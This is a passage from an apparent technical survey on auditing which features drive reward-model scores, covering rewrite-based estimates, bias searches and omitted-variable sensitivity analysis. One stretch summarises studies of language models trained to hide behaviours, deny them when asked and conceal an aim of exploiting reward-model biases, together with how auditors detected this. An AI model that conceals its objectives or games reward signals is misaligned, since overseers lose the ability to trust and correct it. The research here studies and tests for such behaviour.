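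The first assumption fails for any side effect that is added and removed along with the concept. If the rewriter adds 0.3 units of confidence whenever it adds citations, and removes that confidence when it removes the citations, the two rewrites score 1.9 and 1.4, so the estimate is 0.5, the same as from a single careless edit. Double rewriting removes the effect of fixing typos but not the effect of confidence, which is the kind of driver that biased the regression.

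The second rewrite can also polish the text further. If this adds 0.1 points, the estimate falls to 0.1 for responses that began without citations and rises to 0.3 for those that began with them. The overall average is still right if the two groups are the same size, but the average for each group is wrong.

### How well double rewriting works

Reber and colleagues tested RATE where they could be fairly sure of the true effect. In one test, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much the initial vowel affected a reward model's score. The true effect should be close to zero. As they added more typos, RATE's estimate stayed near zero, but the naive estimate (the average reward of reviews with the vowel minus that of reviews without it) became more negative. The estimate from a single rewrite also became more negative, because GPT-4o corrected typos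 without being instructed to.

In another test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and estimated the effect of length while increasing the correlation between length and positive sentiment in the sample. The naive estimate rose with the correlation, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and RATE's estimate again stayed near zero. These tests are good evidence that RATE is robust to correlations in the dataset, but weaker evidence about side effects that accompany the concept, since a rewriter is unlikely to add typos when it makes a response start with a vowel.

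On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported "length bias" may be mostly an artifact of naive evaluation. They print eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a dataset of plain-language explanations, with rewards from ArmoRM. Four were originally short and four long, and they give these estimates for the effect of length:

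| Method | Originally short | Originally long | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | – | – | 0.014 |
| Single rewrite | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| RATE | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

With only eight answers, the RATE estimate has a standard error of about 0.003, so it is indistinguishable from zero. The single-rewrite estimate is about 3.5 standard errors above zero.

One of the eight is a carelessly typed list of the advantages of solid-state drives. It scored 0.134 originally, 0.174 after GPT-4o lengthened it and 0.163 after GPT-4o shortened it again. About three-quarters of the gain remained after the shortening, presumably because the list stayed tidy. But the first item in the shortened list is still longer than the original item. If the second rewrite doesn't fully undo the first, RATE compares texts that differ less in length, which may explain part of the fall in the estimated effect.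 An auditor can correct for this by dividing the estimated effect by the actual difference in words.

The method is cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, but the concept has to apply to the text. When GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to change its sentiment and then change it back, the final version described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size".

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to test four reward models and three language-model judges for five suspected biases. The models preferred the version with more list formatting in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. Across all five biases, they disagreed with the majority of three human raters 39.4% of the time. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

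Some of the edits changed more than the concept they were labeled with. In one example, the wordier version of an answer about exercise also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it contains more information and more jargon. These additions appear and disappear with the extra length, so a second rewrite doesn't cancel them.

### Opposite edits and placebo edits

Two other designs separate the effect of a concept from the effect of being edited. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had language models rewrite 120 conference papers in opposite directions on each of six rhetorical dimensions, then had five language models review the rewritten versions. Stating a paper's novelty more assertively and signposting its contributions more clearly each raised its overall score by 0.19 on average, so the two would seem equally important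 from these edits alone.

Of the opposite edits, stating the novelty more cautiously lowered the score by 0.35, but making the contributions less prominent raised it by 0.05. The gap between the two directions was therefore 0.54 for novelty but only 0.14 for contributions, so some of the apparent benefit of signposting the contributions came from the rewriting itself.

A placebo edit changes a similar amount of text without touching the concept. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, masks the correct answer in one copy of a passage and some other words in another. Subtracting one effect from the other cancels out the effect of masking itself. An auditor could likewise compare removing a citation with removing an equally long phrase.

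*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) shows why such a comparison is needed. The paper uses GPT-4o to edit each response in a pair along 15 fixed attributes, including assertiveness, verbosity and harmlessness. The edits make the winning response worse and the losing response better, and an attribute counts as strongly relevant if its edit reverses the reward model's preference. By this method, a reward model trained on harmlessness data was more sensitive to harmlessness than two models without that training, as one would expect.

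But even random edits can easily make a winning response lose. On the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, at least one of the 15 attribute edits to the winning response reversed the preference in 81% of pairs, and at least one of 15 random edits did so in 84%. The random edits changed the meaning somewhat more, which may partly explain why they reversed so many preferences. Losing responses are a much better test, because attribute edits made them win in 98% of pairs and random edits in only 23%.

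### Testing explanations that a language model proposes

RewardExplainer, by He and colleagues, trains a language model to read a pair of responses and propose specific reasons for the reward model's preference, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it," without relying on a fixed list of attributes. Another language model then tests each proposal by adding the feature to the lower-scored response, which should raise its reward, and removing the feature from the higher-scored response, which should lower that response's reward.

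Training has two stages. The explainer first imitates proposals by GPT-4o, then learns from the test results to favour proposals that pass both tests over those that don't. On 300 new pairs, with three proposals for each, the share that passed both tests was:

| Reward model | Attributes from a fixed list | GPT-4o's proposals | Best trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 48% |
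| Skywork | 23% | 35% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral | 19% | 38% | 45% |

Feedback from the reward model helps, since on FsfairX the same explainer passed only 32% of the time after the first stage. But a pass requires only a change in the right direction, however small. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, a quarter of the proposals would pass both tests by chance.

The results do not look like pure luck, though. If the changes were random, half the proposals would pass exactly one test. Only 18% of GPT-4o's proposals for FsfairX passed exactly one, while 46% failed both. Some of the proposals that failed both probably named features that the reward model penalises.

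An edit can also pass the test because it changed something other than the concept. One proposal was that the reward model gives higher rewards to answers that clarify the source of their information. To test this, the rewriter changed the answer "FM system" to "According to the statement, FM systems." The reward rose from −1.82 to −0.62, but the edit also corrected the singular to the plural and added a full stop. Two language-model judges gave rewrites of this kind average scores between 9.2 and 9.6 out of 10 for changing only what they should, so a high score doesn't rule out unintended changes.

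He and colleagues compare each edited response with the original and don't rewrite the edited version a second time. The training may therefore favour explanations whose edits happen to improve the text in other ways. Adding a placebo edit to each test would show how often this happens.

### What a failed test means

When a proposal fails, the simplest explanation is that the reward model doesn't respond to the feature, but the edit may also have been bad. It could have left the feature in place or introduced something that offset its effect. For example, adding a citation makes a response longer, which lowers the score if the reward model penalises length.

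Or the feature may matter only in some contexts. For the question "Why are waves always on land?", the trained explainer proposed that the reward model scores answers higher when they invite the user to say which type of wave they mean. Adding this invitation to the lower-scored answer raised its reward by 2.5 points, while removing it from the higher-scored answer lowered its reward by only 0.3. The invitation may add less reward to an answer that already explains several kinds of wave. But the edit to the lower-scored answer also replaced an irrelevant question about the moon, which could account for much of the gain.

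An auditor can distinguish these cases with more edits. Scoring the edited text for the concept shows whether the edit worked, and repeating the test with a different rewriter shows whether the result depends on which model made the edits. If the edits are sound, the auditor can group the results by type of prompt. A real effect may average to zero if it is positive for technical questions and negative for personal ones. If sound edits have no effect for any type of prompt, the explanation is probably false.

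### Steering text along learned features

Editing by instruction requires a name for the concept. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, vary text without naming a concept, by increasing the value of a chosen sparse-autoencoder feature inside a language model while the model writes. Any reward model could then score the resulting texts, so an auditor could test a feature that is hard to describe in words.

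The group wrote 25 versions of each response, with steering strengths from zero upwards, producing 607,500 texts. Some features became steadily stronger in the text as the steering increased. Others barely changed at first and then jumped, or did not change at all. Features in the middle layers generally gave the best combination of control and readable text.

Feldman and colleagues warn that steering is "rarely 'surgical'" and probably changes related features. If texts with high and low levels of the feature are otherwise alike on average, the difference between their average outcomes is the feature's effect. If not, this difference is biased by at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how far apart the two groups are in their other properties and L is the most that the expected outcome can change per unit of that distance. To calculate this bound, an auditor would have to know L and δ for properties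 that nobody has named. Feldman and colleagues instead adjust for a numerical representation of the rest of the text, but this causes other problems because the representation also contains the feature.

Their tests used simulated outcomes with a known effect, so they show that the statistics can work but not how a real reward model responds to steered text.

### What an edit cannot measure

Even a perfect edit measures only the effect of the edited concept. In the running example, editing source-citing gives an effect of 0.2 whether the effect of confidence is zero, 1.0 or 5.0.

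The regression's estimate was 0.7, which is 0.5 higher than the edit's. If the source-citing scores are accurate, that gap must come from something else that varies with source-citing, but its size doesn't show how strong that other driver is. A driver with an effect of 1.0 and a slope of 0.5 on source-citing produces the same gap as one with an effect of 5.0 and a slope of 0.1, though the second could account for far more of the variation in the margins. A driver unrelated to source-citing produces no gap, however strong it is, and the auditor can't test it by editing until they have found it.

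## Searching for preferences that nobody listed

Several groups have searched for preferences without starting from a concept list. They found many that an auditor would be unlikely to list, but few of the groups measured how much of the variation in rewards these preferences account for.

### Scoring every one-word answer

The most exhaustive search covers only very short responses. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. These vocabularies include word fragments, emoji and bits of code, and contain about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma and about 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3.

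Two reward models from the same developer ranked the tokens very differently. The one built on Gemma scored "love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's went mostly to fragments of code. The Llama model also gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score. The researchers suspect that words for minorities appear mostly in the unsafe, rejected examples in the training data.

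The group also compared the models' rankings with one from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. "Black people" came about 200th among more than 7,000 items in the visitors' ranking, but about 6,600th on average in the models' rankings. The visitors are not a representative sample, but a gap this large is hard to explain by sampling.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. The relationship was significant in all ten models when the group prompted for the "best" thing ever, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, so sentiment could explain the pattern. When the group controlled for sentiment, the relationship was significant in two, five and eight models, respectively. Leaving out sentiment had therefore exaggerated the effect of frequency for the positive prompts and probably hidden some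 of it for the negative one.

These scores are exact, but one-word answers have no hedges, citations or structure, and a reward model seldom scores them in practice. The group also used an optimisation method to search for longer high-scoring strings, many of which were ungrammatical.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used 54 prompts and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups to trace the difference between "love" and "freedom". Agency words, such as "success", concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "friends", concern relationships. On positive prompts, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

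The base models already differed in this way before any preference training. The group showed this by treating the difference between two language models as a reward. If a token has probability p under one model and q under the other, log q − log p is, up to scale and a constant, the reward that would turn the first model into the second. Tokens that neither model would ever write can have huge log ratios, so the group weighted each by its average probability:

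score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p).

With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of models.

The group then trained its own reward models on a Llama and a Gemma base with the same data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the gap seemed to require roughly 100,000 pairs or more. That was not enough for a third base, Qwen, which still differed from the other two. A published pair of reward models trained on more than 630,000 preferences also had a large gap, perhaps because their training method preserves more of the base model.

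The Llama and Gemma reward models learned from the same preference pairs, so an explanation of that data would be the same for both. An auditor can find this difference between them only by examining the models themselves. It is easy to name once found, but the experiments don't show how much it affects the scores of ordinary, longer responses.

### Asking a language model to look

Other searches use language models to propose preferences in longer responses. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026), a language model reads sampled responses with their rewards and suggests attributes that might raise the score. Other models test each suggestion by editing responses. The search keeps the attributes that most raise the reward and that a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, most disfavors. It then generates variations on them and repeats the test.

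The group applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Across 20 topics, the search produced 17 candidate attributes, all from seven of the topics. On new prompts, 13 of the 17 significantly raised the reward, and for ten of those 13, the judge significantly preferred the version without the attribute. These ten included claiming to learn continuously from interactions and putting three spaces between words.

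The search found the spacing preference partly by luck, and might never have tried spacing without a typo in one sampled response. The typo led the language model to propose typographical errors, which lowered the reward by 0.40 points. The next variation, doubled words, lowered it by 0.76. Extra spaces between words then raised it by 0.91, and the last variation, triple spaces, raised it by 0.41.

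A proposed description can also be too narrow. For questions about invented events, the search found that the reward model favoured brief, uncited quotations from officials. Wang and colleagues then wrote and tested a broader attribute, plausible but false details, and found that it raised the reward by 2.5 points on average.

Some preferences also appear only on certain kinds of prompts. Adding lists changed the reward by 0.02 points on a broad mix of prompts but raised it by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. A single weight for lists would hide this difference.

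The method searches only for attributes that the judge rates as undesirable, so it would discard an unlisted attribute that affects the reward but that people approve of. Leaving out such an attribute can bias the weights on the named concepts just as much as leaving out an undesirable one.

RewardExplainer can also search for general preferences. He et al. used it to explain 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral, then combined the explanations that passed editing tests into six suspected biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Fine-tuning reward models on data designed to counter these biases made them more robust, which suggests that at least some of the biases were real.

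*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches the preference data instead of a reward model. A language model reads examples without their labels and writes each suspected pattern as a short computer expression that is true or false of a text. The method keeps patterns that are significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

On RewardBench 2, this approach recovered several known patterns, including length, formatting and refusals. Apologetic refusals in the safety subset had an odds ratio of 161. That pattern may not be a shortcut, because refusing is often the right response to an unsafe request. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses these patterns.

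Their editing tests on text classifiers confirmed that BERT used nine of ten patterns found in a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, and that RoBERTa used six. On two sets of reviews, the classifier used none of the 13 patterns that could be tested. A pattern in the preference data is therefore only a candidate for an unnamed driver, because the reward model may not use it. The method also misses topic, style and anything else that a true-or-false expression cannot capture.

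### Likeness to a model's writing style

To measure the sensitivity to style mentioned earlier, Fein and colleagues computed how probable each response was under ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For language model m, let s_m be the log-probability of the response divided by its length in bytes. Their measure of likeness is

Δs_m = s_m − median of s over the other nine models.

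Subtracting the median removes much of what makes a response likely under any model, such as common phrasing. A positive value means the response is more typical of model m than of the others.

They correlated this measure with the rewards that five reward models gave to 4,800 responses. The rank correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with particular language models. Squaring these correlations shows that a typical style accounts for about 1% of the variance in reward ranks and the strongest ones for 4–16%. The ten styles together must account for at least as much as the strongest one, but the group does not report a joint figure.

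These correlations do not estimate a causal effect, because a response typical of a strong language model may also be more accurate or better organised. They also pool responses to different prompts, whose scores reward models are not trained to compare. Comparing responses to the same prompt would give a cleaner test.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* that reward models pick up which chatbot wrote a response. They trained a small reward model on 25 different subsets of a preference dataset, with each pair in 20 of them. They measured memorisation as the average probability the model gave to the person's actual choice when it had trained on that pair, minus the average when it had not. They then predicted this difference from 84 annotated features of each response, such as politeness and emotion, and from the dataset's records about users and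 chatbots.

In PRISM, where responses come from 21 chatbots, the chatbot's identity was among the strongest predictors of memorisation. The reward model never receives the chatbot's name, so it must rely on traces in the text. Verhoeven and colleagues caution that these are associations. Some chatbots write better answers than others, so the name may reflect qualities of the answers that the 84 features miss.

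Together, the long list of features and the records explained 52% of the variation in how well the reward models ranked unseen pairs on PRISM, and 38% on Community Alignment. Some of the unexplained variation is noise, because for each pair, only five reward models had not trained on it.

Fein and colleagues also tested which biases a simple correction can remove. As in *reward-lens*, they take the average difference in activations between examples with and without a property, here in the last hidden state, and scale it to a unit vector p. They replace each hidden state h with h − (p·h)p. Since the reward is v·h plus a constant, this subtracts (p·h)(v·p) from the score.

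The correction reduced biases related to length, expressed uncertainty and answer position. In one older reward model, it cut the rank correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The correction did not work for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues used questions that each reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it 24–63% of the time. The correction could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Adding "agreement" to a concept explanation's vocabulary may therefore not be enough, since one weight cannot separate deference from correctness. Fein and colleagues also class style as a complex bias, because it is entangled with content.

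An auditor can still add Δs_m to the regression as an unnamed column. This would reduce the remainder and any bias that style causes in the other weights. But a developer who learned that responses score higher when they resemble Qwen's would not know which words or habits to change.

Subliminal learning may be a more extreme case. Researchers reported in 2025 that a language model fine-tuned on number sequences from another model could acquire that model's preferences, such as a fondness for owls, even though the numbers had no apparent connection to them. The effect depended on the two models having the same or closely matched base models. The result suggests that training text can carry information that readers cannot see, and reward models often train on text written by language models. But the researchers tested what a model learns from training, not whether a reward model gives higher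 scores to text with such hidden traces.

### How often audits find planted preferences

Nobody knows how many preferences these searches miss. Researchers can estimate a method's detection rate by planting preferences and checking how many the method finds.

Wang and colleagues did this on a small scale by adding points to a reward whenever a response contained section headers, contained a list or opened with a word like "Sure". The language model that suggests attributes could find the planted opening even when random noise almost hid its effect on the reward. This suggests that the model was partly guessing from the responses alone, without using their scores, which makes the result less impressive. The model did best when some responses had the attribute and others did not. The success rates are rough because each setting had only ten trials, but the model clearly cannot propose an attribute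 that no sampled response contains, and later variations only sometimes make up for that.

Larger tests have used chatbots instead of reward models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 language models to each show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and to deny it when asked. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

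With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It uses another model to write varied openings, which the target continues as plain text. Tools that read the target's activations did worse than the best conversational tools, and one of them reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

The agent's success varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. With conversation alone, it found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. When it also had summaries of test conversations from another auditing tool, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. An auditor who doesn't know what is hidden can't tell which of these rates applies.

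Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known planted case, a chatbot trained to exploit supposed biases of reward models and to conceal this aim. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the chatbot from Llama 3.3 70B using documents that described 52 such biases, including a preference for unnecessary decimal places and film recommendations. The rebuilt model also exploited five biases that the team had kept out of the later training.

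After the model was trained to conceal its aim, its answers to automated questioning almost never revealed that aim. In the original experiment, 1.2% of samples revealed information about the biases when the model wrote the user's next message, and 11.4% did when it continued a third-person description of the assistant. In the replication, both methods revealed almost nothing.

One feature in a sparse autoencoder was active when the model exploited several quite different biases. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responds mostly to technical text such as chemistry. The team doesn't know whether finding this feature would have led an auditor to the hidden aim.

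These rates don't transfer directly to reward models. A reward model returns only a number, so it can't give an auditor false answers, and scoring another response takes very little compute. But it also can't describe its own behaviour. In AuditBench, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It gained much less on models trained on examples of the behaviour, and reward models also learn from examples.

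### Whether a list can be completed

Each discovery is some reason for optimism that a vocabulary can grow until little is left unexplained. Spacing, word frequency, false details and agency are easy to name after the fact, and even style can be measured. The discoveries are also a reason for pessimism, because earlier lists lacked these preferences and nothing in their concept weights revealed the omission.

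OpenAI's experience with goblins supports both views. Users first complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. OpenAI linked the habit to a reward signal only after a later model, GPT-5.4, used the words even more, and GPT-5.5 was already in training when it found the root cause. Once it knew the cause, it could remove the signal and filter the training data. A further search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, so "goblin" was too narrow a name for the habit.

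When a regression reproduces only 70% of a reward model's choices, as Calderon and colleagues' did, something is clearly missing or badly measured. The pessimist's claim is therefore too strong if it means that there was no warning at all. But the unexplained 30% doesn't show what is missing or badly measured, or which of the named weights are wrong because of it.

A small remainder is also weak evidence that no rare feature affects the reward. Suppose one response in a thousand has triple spaces, this adds 1 point to the reward, and margins have a standard deviation of 3 points. Spacing then accounts for about 0.02% of the variance in margins, so a list that omits it could still have an R² above 0.99. Omitting it would also hardly change the weights on named concepts, unlike omitting style, which probably varies with length, formatting and tone. But a chatbot trained against this reward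 model could still learn to use triple spaces if it produced them during training.

Longer lists are therefore useful, especially for common drivers, but a search that finds nothing new does not prove that a list is complete. On the RewardBench 2 subset that tests whether responses follow precise instructions, UNMASK tried 95 candidate patterns and rejected all of them. Ravuru and Srivastava note that the subset may have no surface patterns, or only ones that their expressions cannot represent.

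## How strong an unnamed driver would have to be

An auditor with a table of concept weights must still decide how much to trust the weights, because an edit tests one concept at a time and no search can prove that a vocabulary is complete. The auditor can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an omitted variable would have to be to overturn a result, then consider whether an unnamed driver that strong is plausible.

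Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, traces the idea to a 1959 paper by Cornfield and colleagues. They considered whether a hidden trait could explain the link between smoking and lung cancer, and how closely it would need to be tied to each. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, write that researchers often assume, without enough justification or sensitivity analysis, that they have measured every relevant confounder.

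### Movement in the weight and in R²

When adding controls barely changes a coefficient, economists often take that as a sign that omitted variables matter little. Oster (2016) points out in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability* that the coefficient may be stable only because the controls are poor. A poor control also adds little to R², so the change in the coefficient is informative only in proportion to the change in R². Oster found that only two of 27 well-cited economics papers that relied on stable coefficients mentioned this.

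Altonji, Elder and Taber had proposed a formal version of the argument in 2005. They calculated how strongly the unobserved variables would have to be related to the variable of interest, compared with the observed ones, for the true effect to be zero. They assumed that a regression with every relevant variable in it would have an R² of 1. Oster lets the researcher choose this maximum, Rmax, and calculates an adjusted coefficient. In its simplest form,

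β* = β₁ − δ(β₀ − β₁)(Rmax − R₁²)/(R₁² − R₀²).

Here β₀ and R₀² come from the regression without controls, β₁ and R₁² from the regression with them, and δ is how strongly the unobserved variables relate to the variable of interest, compared with how strongly the controls do.

The formula works perfectly in the earlier example of sentence brevity as a proxy for confidence. Source-citing has a true weight of 0.2. On its own it gets a weight of 0.800 and an R² of 0.500, and adding brevity changes these to 0.566 and 0.695. With δ and Rmax both set to 1,

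β* = 0.566 − 0.234 × (0.305/0.195) = 0.20.

The adjustment works because brevity is confidence plus random error, so the part of confidence that brevity captures relates to source-citing in the same way as the part it misses.

Economists have to guess Rmax. Luck and misreporting affect recorded wages, so even a complete list of causes would not predict them perfectly. Oster suggests 1.3 times the R² of the regression with controls. Oster chose this value so that at least 90% of results from a sample of randomized studies would survive the adjustment. About 45% of the non-randomized results Oster examined would also survive.

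For a deterministic reward model, Rmax is 1, because a regression that included every driver in the right form would predict the margins exactly. Oster's rule of thumb would be too lenient, setting Rmax at 0.90 in the brevity example and giving an adjusted weight of 0.32. If R² were 0.34, the rough equivalent of the 70% accuracy that Calderon and colleagues reached on two reward models, the rule would set Rmax at 0.44 and make the adjustment less than a sixth as large as it should be. Auditors who explain human choices, or the verdicts of a judge that samples its words at random, still have to guess Rmax.

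Auditors also have to guess δ, and a wrong guess can make the adjustment harmful. Suppose that citations lengthen sentences, as in the earlier variant where adding brevity raised the weight on source-citing from 0.80 to 0.96. The guessed δ then implies that the unobserved variables would push the weight further in the same direction, and the formula returns 1.20, six times the true value. The adjustment also doesn't help if the controls are unrelated to the concept, because adding them doesn't change the weight. The formula then makes no correction, however large the bias.

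A δ of 1 need not mean that observed and unobserved variables are equally important, though researchers usually read it that way. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026) show this in *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* by supposing that chance decides which half of all possible variables a researcher observes. A sensible measure of relative importance should then approach 1 as the number of variables grows, but Oster's δ can approach any number unless the observed and unobserved variables are uncorrelated. Concepts scored from the same text almost always correlate, so an auditor should not assume that a δ of 1 means equal importance.

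### Two shares of variation

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, describe an omitted variable by two partial R² values. For an unnamed driver, the first, R²_r, is the share of the variation in the margin that the driver explains after the regression has accounted for all the named concepts. The second, R²_c, is the share of the variation in one named concept that the driver explains after accounting for the other named concepts. The omitted variable bias in that concept's weight has the size

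|bias| = √(R²_r × R²_c / (1 − R²_c)) × s_r/s_c,

where s_r is the standard deviation of what remains of the margin after the regression on all the named concepts, and s_c is the standard deviation of what remains of the concept after a regression on the others. The auditor can calculate both standard deviations from the data.

This is the earlier bias formula written in terms of shares of variation. In the reward model where source-citing has a true weight of 0.2 and confidence has an effect of 1.0, the two correlate at 0.5. Confidence explains everything that source-citing leaves unexplained in the margin, so R²_r is 1, and it explains a quarter of the variation in source-citing, so R²_c is 0.25. With s_r = 0.87 and s_c = 1, the bias is √(0.25/0.75) × 0.87 = 0.5, as before. The new form is more convenient for an unidentified driver because a share of variation has no units, whereas an auditor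 can't sensibly guess how many reward points one unit of an unknown property adds.

Cinelli and Hazlett summarise the result in a single number, the robustness value. It is the partial R² that an omitted variable would need, with both the concept and the outcome, to reduce an estimate to zero:

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |t|/√df.

Here t is the weight divided by its standard error, and df is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of pairs minus the number of concepts.

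Suppose a concept weight has a t-statistic of 10 with 10,000 degrees of freedom. Then f = 10/100 = 0.1, and

RV = ½(√(0.0001 + 0.04) − 0.01) = 0.095.

A driver that explains 9.5% of the remaining variation in both the concept and the margin could therefore reduce the weight to zero. It would need to explain about 7.7% of each to bring zero just inside the 95% confidence interval.

A driver that is weaker on one side can make up for it on the other. For the same concept weight, these combinations are all just strong enough:

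| Share of the margin's remaining variation explained | Share of the concept's remaining variation needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 25% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 1.0% |

The last row is Cinelli and Hazlett's "extreme scenario", in which the driver explains all the remaining variation in the margin. The driver then needs a share of f²/(1 + f²), which equals the share of the margin's variation that the concept itself explains after accounting for the other concepts.

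A t-statistic of 10 is very strong evidence against chance, but it is a poor measure of robustness to omitted variables. With 100 degrees of freedom instead of 10,000, the same t-statistic would give a robustness value of 62%. If the auditor scores 100 times as many pairs, the t-statistic rises to about 100, but f and the robustness value stay about the same. A large sample can therefore make a weight highly significant even if a weak driver could explain it away.

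### Why the extreme scenario fits a reward model

The last row of the table applies to a deterministic reward model. This is an inference from the formula. For each pair, let G be the total contribution to the margin of everything that the named concepts' weights leave out. The margin is exactly the weighted sum of the named concepts plus G, so G explains 100% of the variation in the margin that the named concepts leave unexplained. The bias in a concept's weight then depends only on how much of that concept's variation G explains. In the worked case, 1% is enough to reduce the weight to zero, and anything more can reverse its sign.

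G includes more than single missing properties. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett note in *sensemakr*, their guide to software for these calculations, that the omitted part of a regression can consist of many variables acting together or of nonlinear effects of named variables. G would therefore include an interaction between politeness and the topic of the prompt, as well as the bend in the effect of length.

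G mixes many things, so a single driver within it may have to explain much more of the variation in source-citing than the 1% threshold suggests. If confidence accounts for a tenth of G's variation and the rest is unrelated to source-citing, G explains only about a tenth as much of source-citing as confidence does. Confidence would then have to explain about 9% of the variation in source-citing to reduce the weight to zero. The robustness value is useful for judging a single suspected driver that accounts for a limited part of the margin. It is misleading as a summary of everything off the list, because readers may think 9.5% is the strength needed on both sides when one side is already at 100%.

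In the running example, the extreme scenario correctly distinguishes the reported sign that can be trusted from the one that can't. When the true weight on source-citing is 0.2 and the auditor reports 0.7, the unnamed drivers would have to explain 40% of the variation in source-citing to reduce the reported weight to zero. Confidence explains 25%, so the sign is correct. When the true weight is −0.2 and the auditor reports 0.3, the threshold is 11%, which confidence exceeds, and the reported sign is wrong.

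Strezhnev shows that the extreme scenario can be too pessimistic when the variable of interest is the same for everyone in a group. His example is a study of how a county's exposure to rising seas affects its residents' support for climate policy. Differences between residents of the same county can't bias the result, because they all have the same exposure. Only about a third of the remaining variation in attitudes was between counties. Taking this into account raises the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%, and the threshold in the extreme scenario from 0.59% to 1.83%. An auditor could use the same correction to compare the rewards of responses written under different system prompts, since each prompt applies to a whole group of responses. The correction rarely helps with concepts such as politeness, which vary between individual responses.

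### A driver as strong as length

An auditor who knows that 1% is enough still has to judge whether 1% is plausible. A common approach, called benchmarking, compares the omitted variable with one the researcher has measured.

Cinelli and colleagues illustrate this with a survey of 1,276 refugees from Darfur. Those who had been injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 points higher on an index of support for peace. A confounder would need to explain 13.9% of the remaining variation in both injury and attitudes to remove this difference. The case against such a confounder is that the bombing was crude and the militias mostly attacked indiscriminately, except that they targeted women, so it is hard to think of a trait that would predict injury within a village much better than gender. A confounder as strong as gender would lower the estimate to 0.075, and one three times as strong would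 lower it to 0.030.

The answer depends heavily on the benchmark. A confounder a tenth as strong as the village itself would lower the estimate to 0.02, and one a fifth as strong would reverse its sign. Cinelli and colleagues consider such a confounder unlikely, but they base that judgment on knowledge of the conflict rather than on the statistics.

Length is the obvious benchmark for a reward model. Suppose length explains 4% of the variation in source-citing that the other named concepts leave unexplained, and the unnamed drivers' total effect, G, is as strongly related to source-citing as length is. Once the regression accounts for length, G explains 0.04/0.96 = 4.2% of the remaining variation in source-citing, more than four times the threshold in the worked case. If the reported weight is 0.3, the true weight could be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.93.

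The division by 0.96 is part of a formal procedure that Cinelli and Hazlett developed because simpler comparisons can mislead. In one of their simulations, a variable has no effect on the outcome, and two equally strong confounders affect both. A researcher who measures only one confounder estimates the effect as 0.5. If the researcher puts that confounder's observed partial R² values straight into the bias formula, adjusting for a second one like it appears to lower the estimate only to 0.31. The formal procedure gives the correct answer, zero. The simple comparison fails because omitting the second confounder also distorts the first one's coefficient, which is 0.5 when the second is left out of the regression and 1.0 when it is included.

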